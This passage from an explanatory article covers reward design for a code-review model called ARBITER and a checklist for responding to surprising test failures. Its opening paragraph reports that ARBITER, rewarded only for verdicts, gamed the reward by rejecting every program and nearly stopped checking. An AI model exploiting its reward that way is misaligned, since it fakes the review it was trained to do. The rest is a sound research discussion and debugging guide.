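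ARBITER's training comes closer to measuring whether a model checks. In one trial run, *Beyond the Verdict* rewarded ARBITER only for giving the right verdict on a program. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, ARBITER could earn most of the reward by rejecting every program. The average number of tool calls per review fell from 4.9 to less than one, and accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final version, ARBITER earned little for a correct rejection alone and most of the reward for finding an input that actually broke the program. Its success rate at finding such inputs rose from 40.6% to 62.7%.

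On hard problems, a separate penalty for approving wrong programs raised the share of ARBITER's approvals that were right from 77.8% to 81.0%, but lowered the share of correct programs that ARBITER approved from 76.7% to 62.9%.

None of these experiments on rewards for code measured how often the trained model followed wrong feedback. Yang and colleagues measured this after training, but for web search and with mostly accurate rewards. An experimenter could train copies of one coding model with different rates of false passes and false failures in the reward, then give them all the same mixture of true and false test reports. Comparing how often each copy broke correct code after a false failure and fixed faulty code after a true one would show whether unreliable rewards had made the model more careful, more likely to ignore feedback altogether, or no different.

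### What to do after a surprising failure

A failure is surprising when the model had good reason to think the program was right. For a long program that has never run, a failure is expected and ordinary debugging is the sensible response. When the failure is surprising, a few quick checks should come before any edit:

1. Run the current program on the failing input and print the result. This shows whether the report describes the current version. If the report gives only a verdict, find the input first.
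2. Work out the correct result from the specification, without using the test's expected value. A new conversation can help if the old one already contains that value.
3. If the program, test and specification all agree but the report still says "failed", give the test runner one program that is known to be right and one that is known to be wrong.
4. Save the current version before changing it. Afterwards, rerun the earlier tests and restore the saved version if the change breaks something that worked.
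5. Tell the user about any conflict that remains, including a test that appears to be wrong.

Suppose the faulty test fails the correct `second_largest`. Running the program on [5, 5, 3] returns 3, so the failure report accurately describes the current program. The specification also requires 3, so the model should keep the program and tell the user that the test seems to have counted the repeated 5 as a separate value.

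The same checks lead to different responses when the facts differ:

| Program returns | Test expects | Specification requires | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | Keep the program and report the faulty test |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | Restore `set` and rerun the tests |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Suspect an outdated report or a faulty test runner |
| 3 | 5 | Unclear | Ask the user whether repeated values count |
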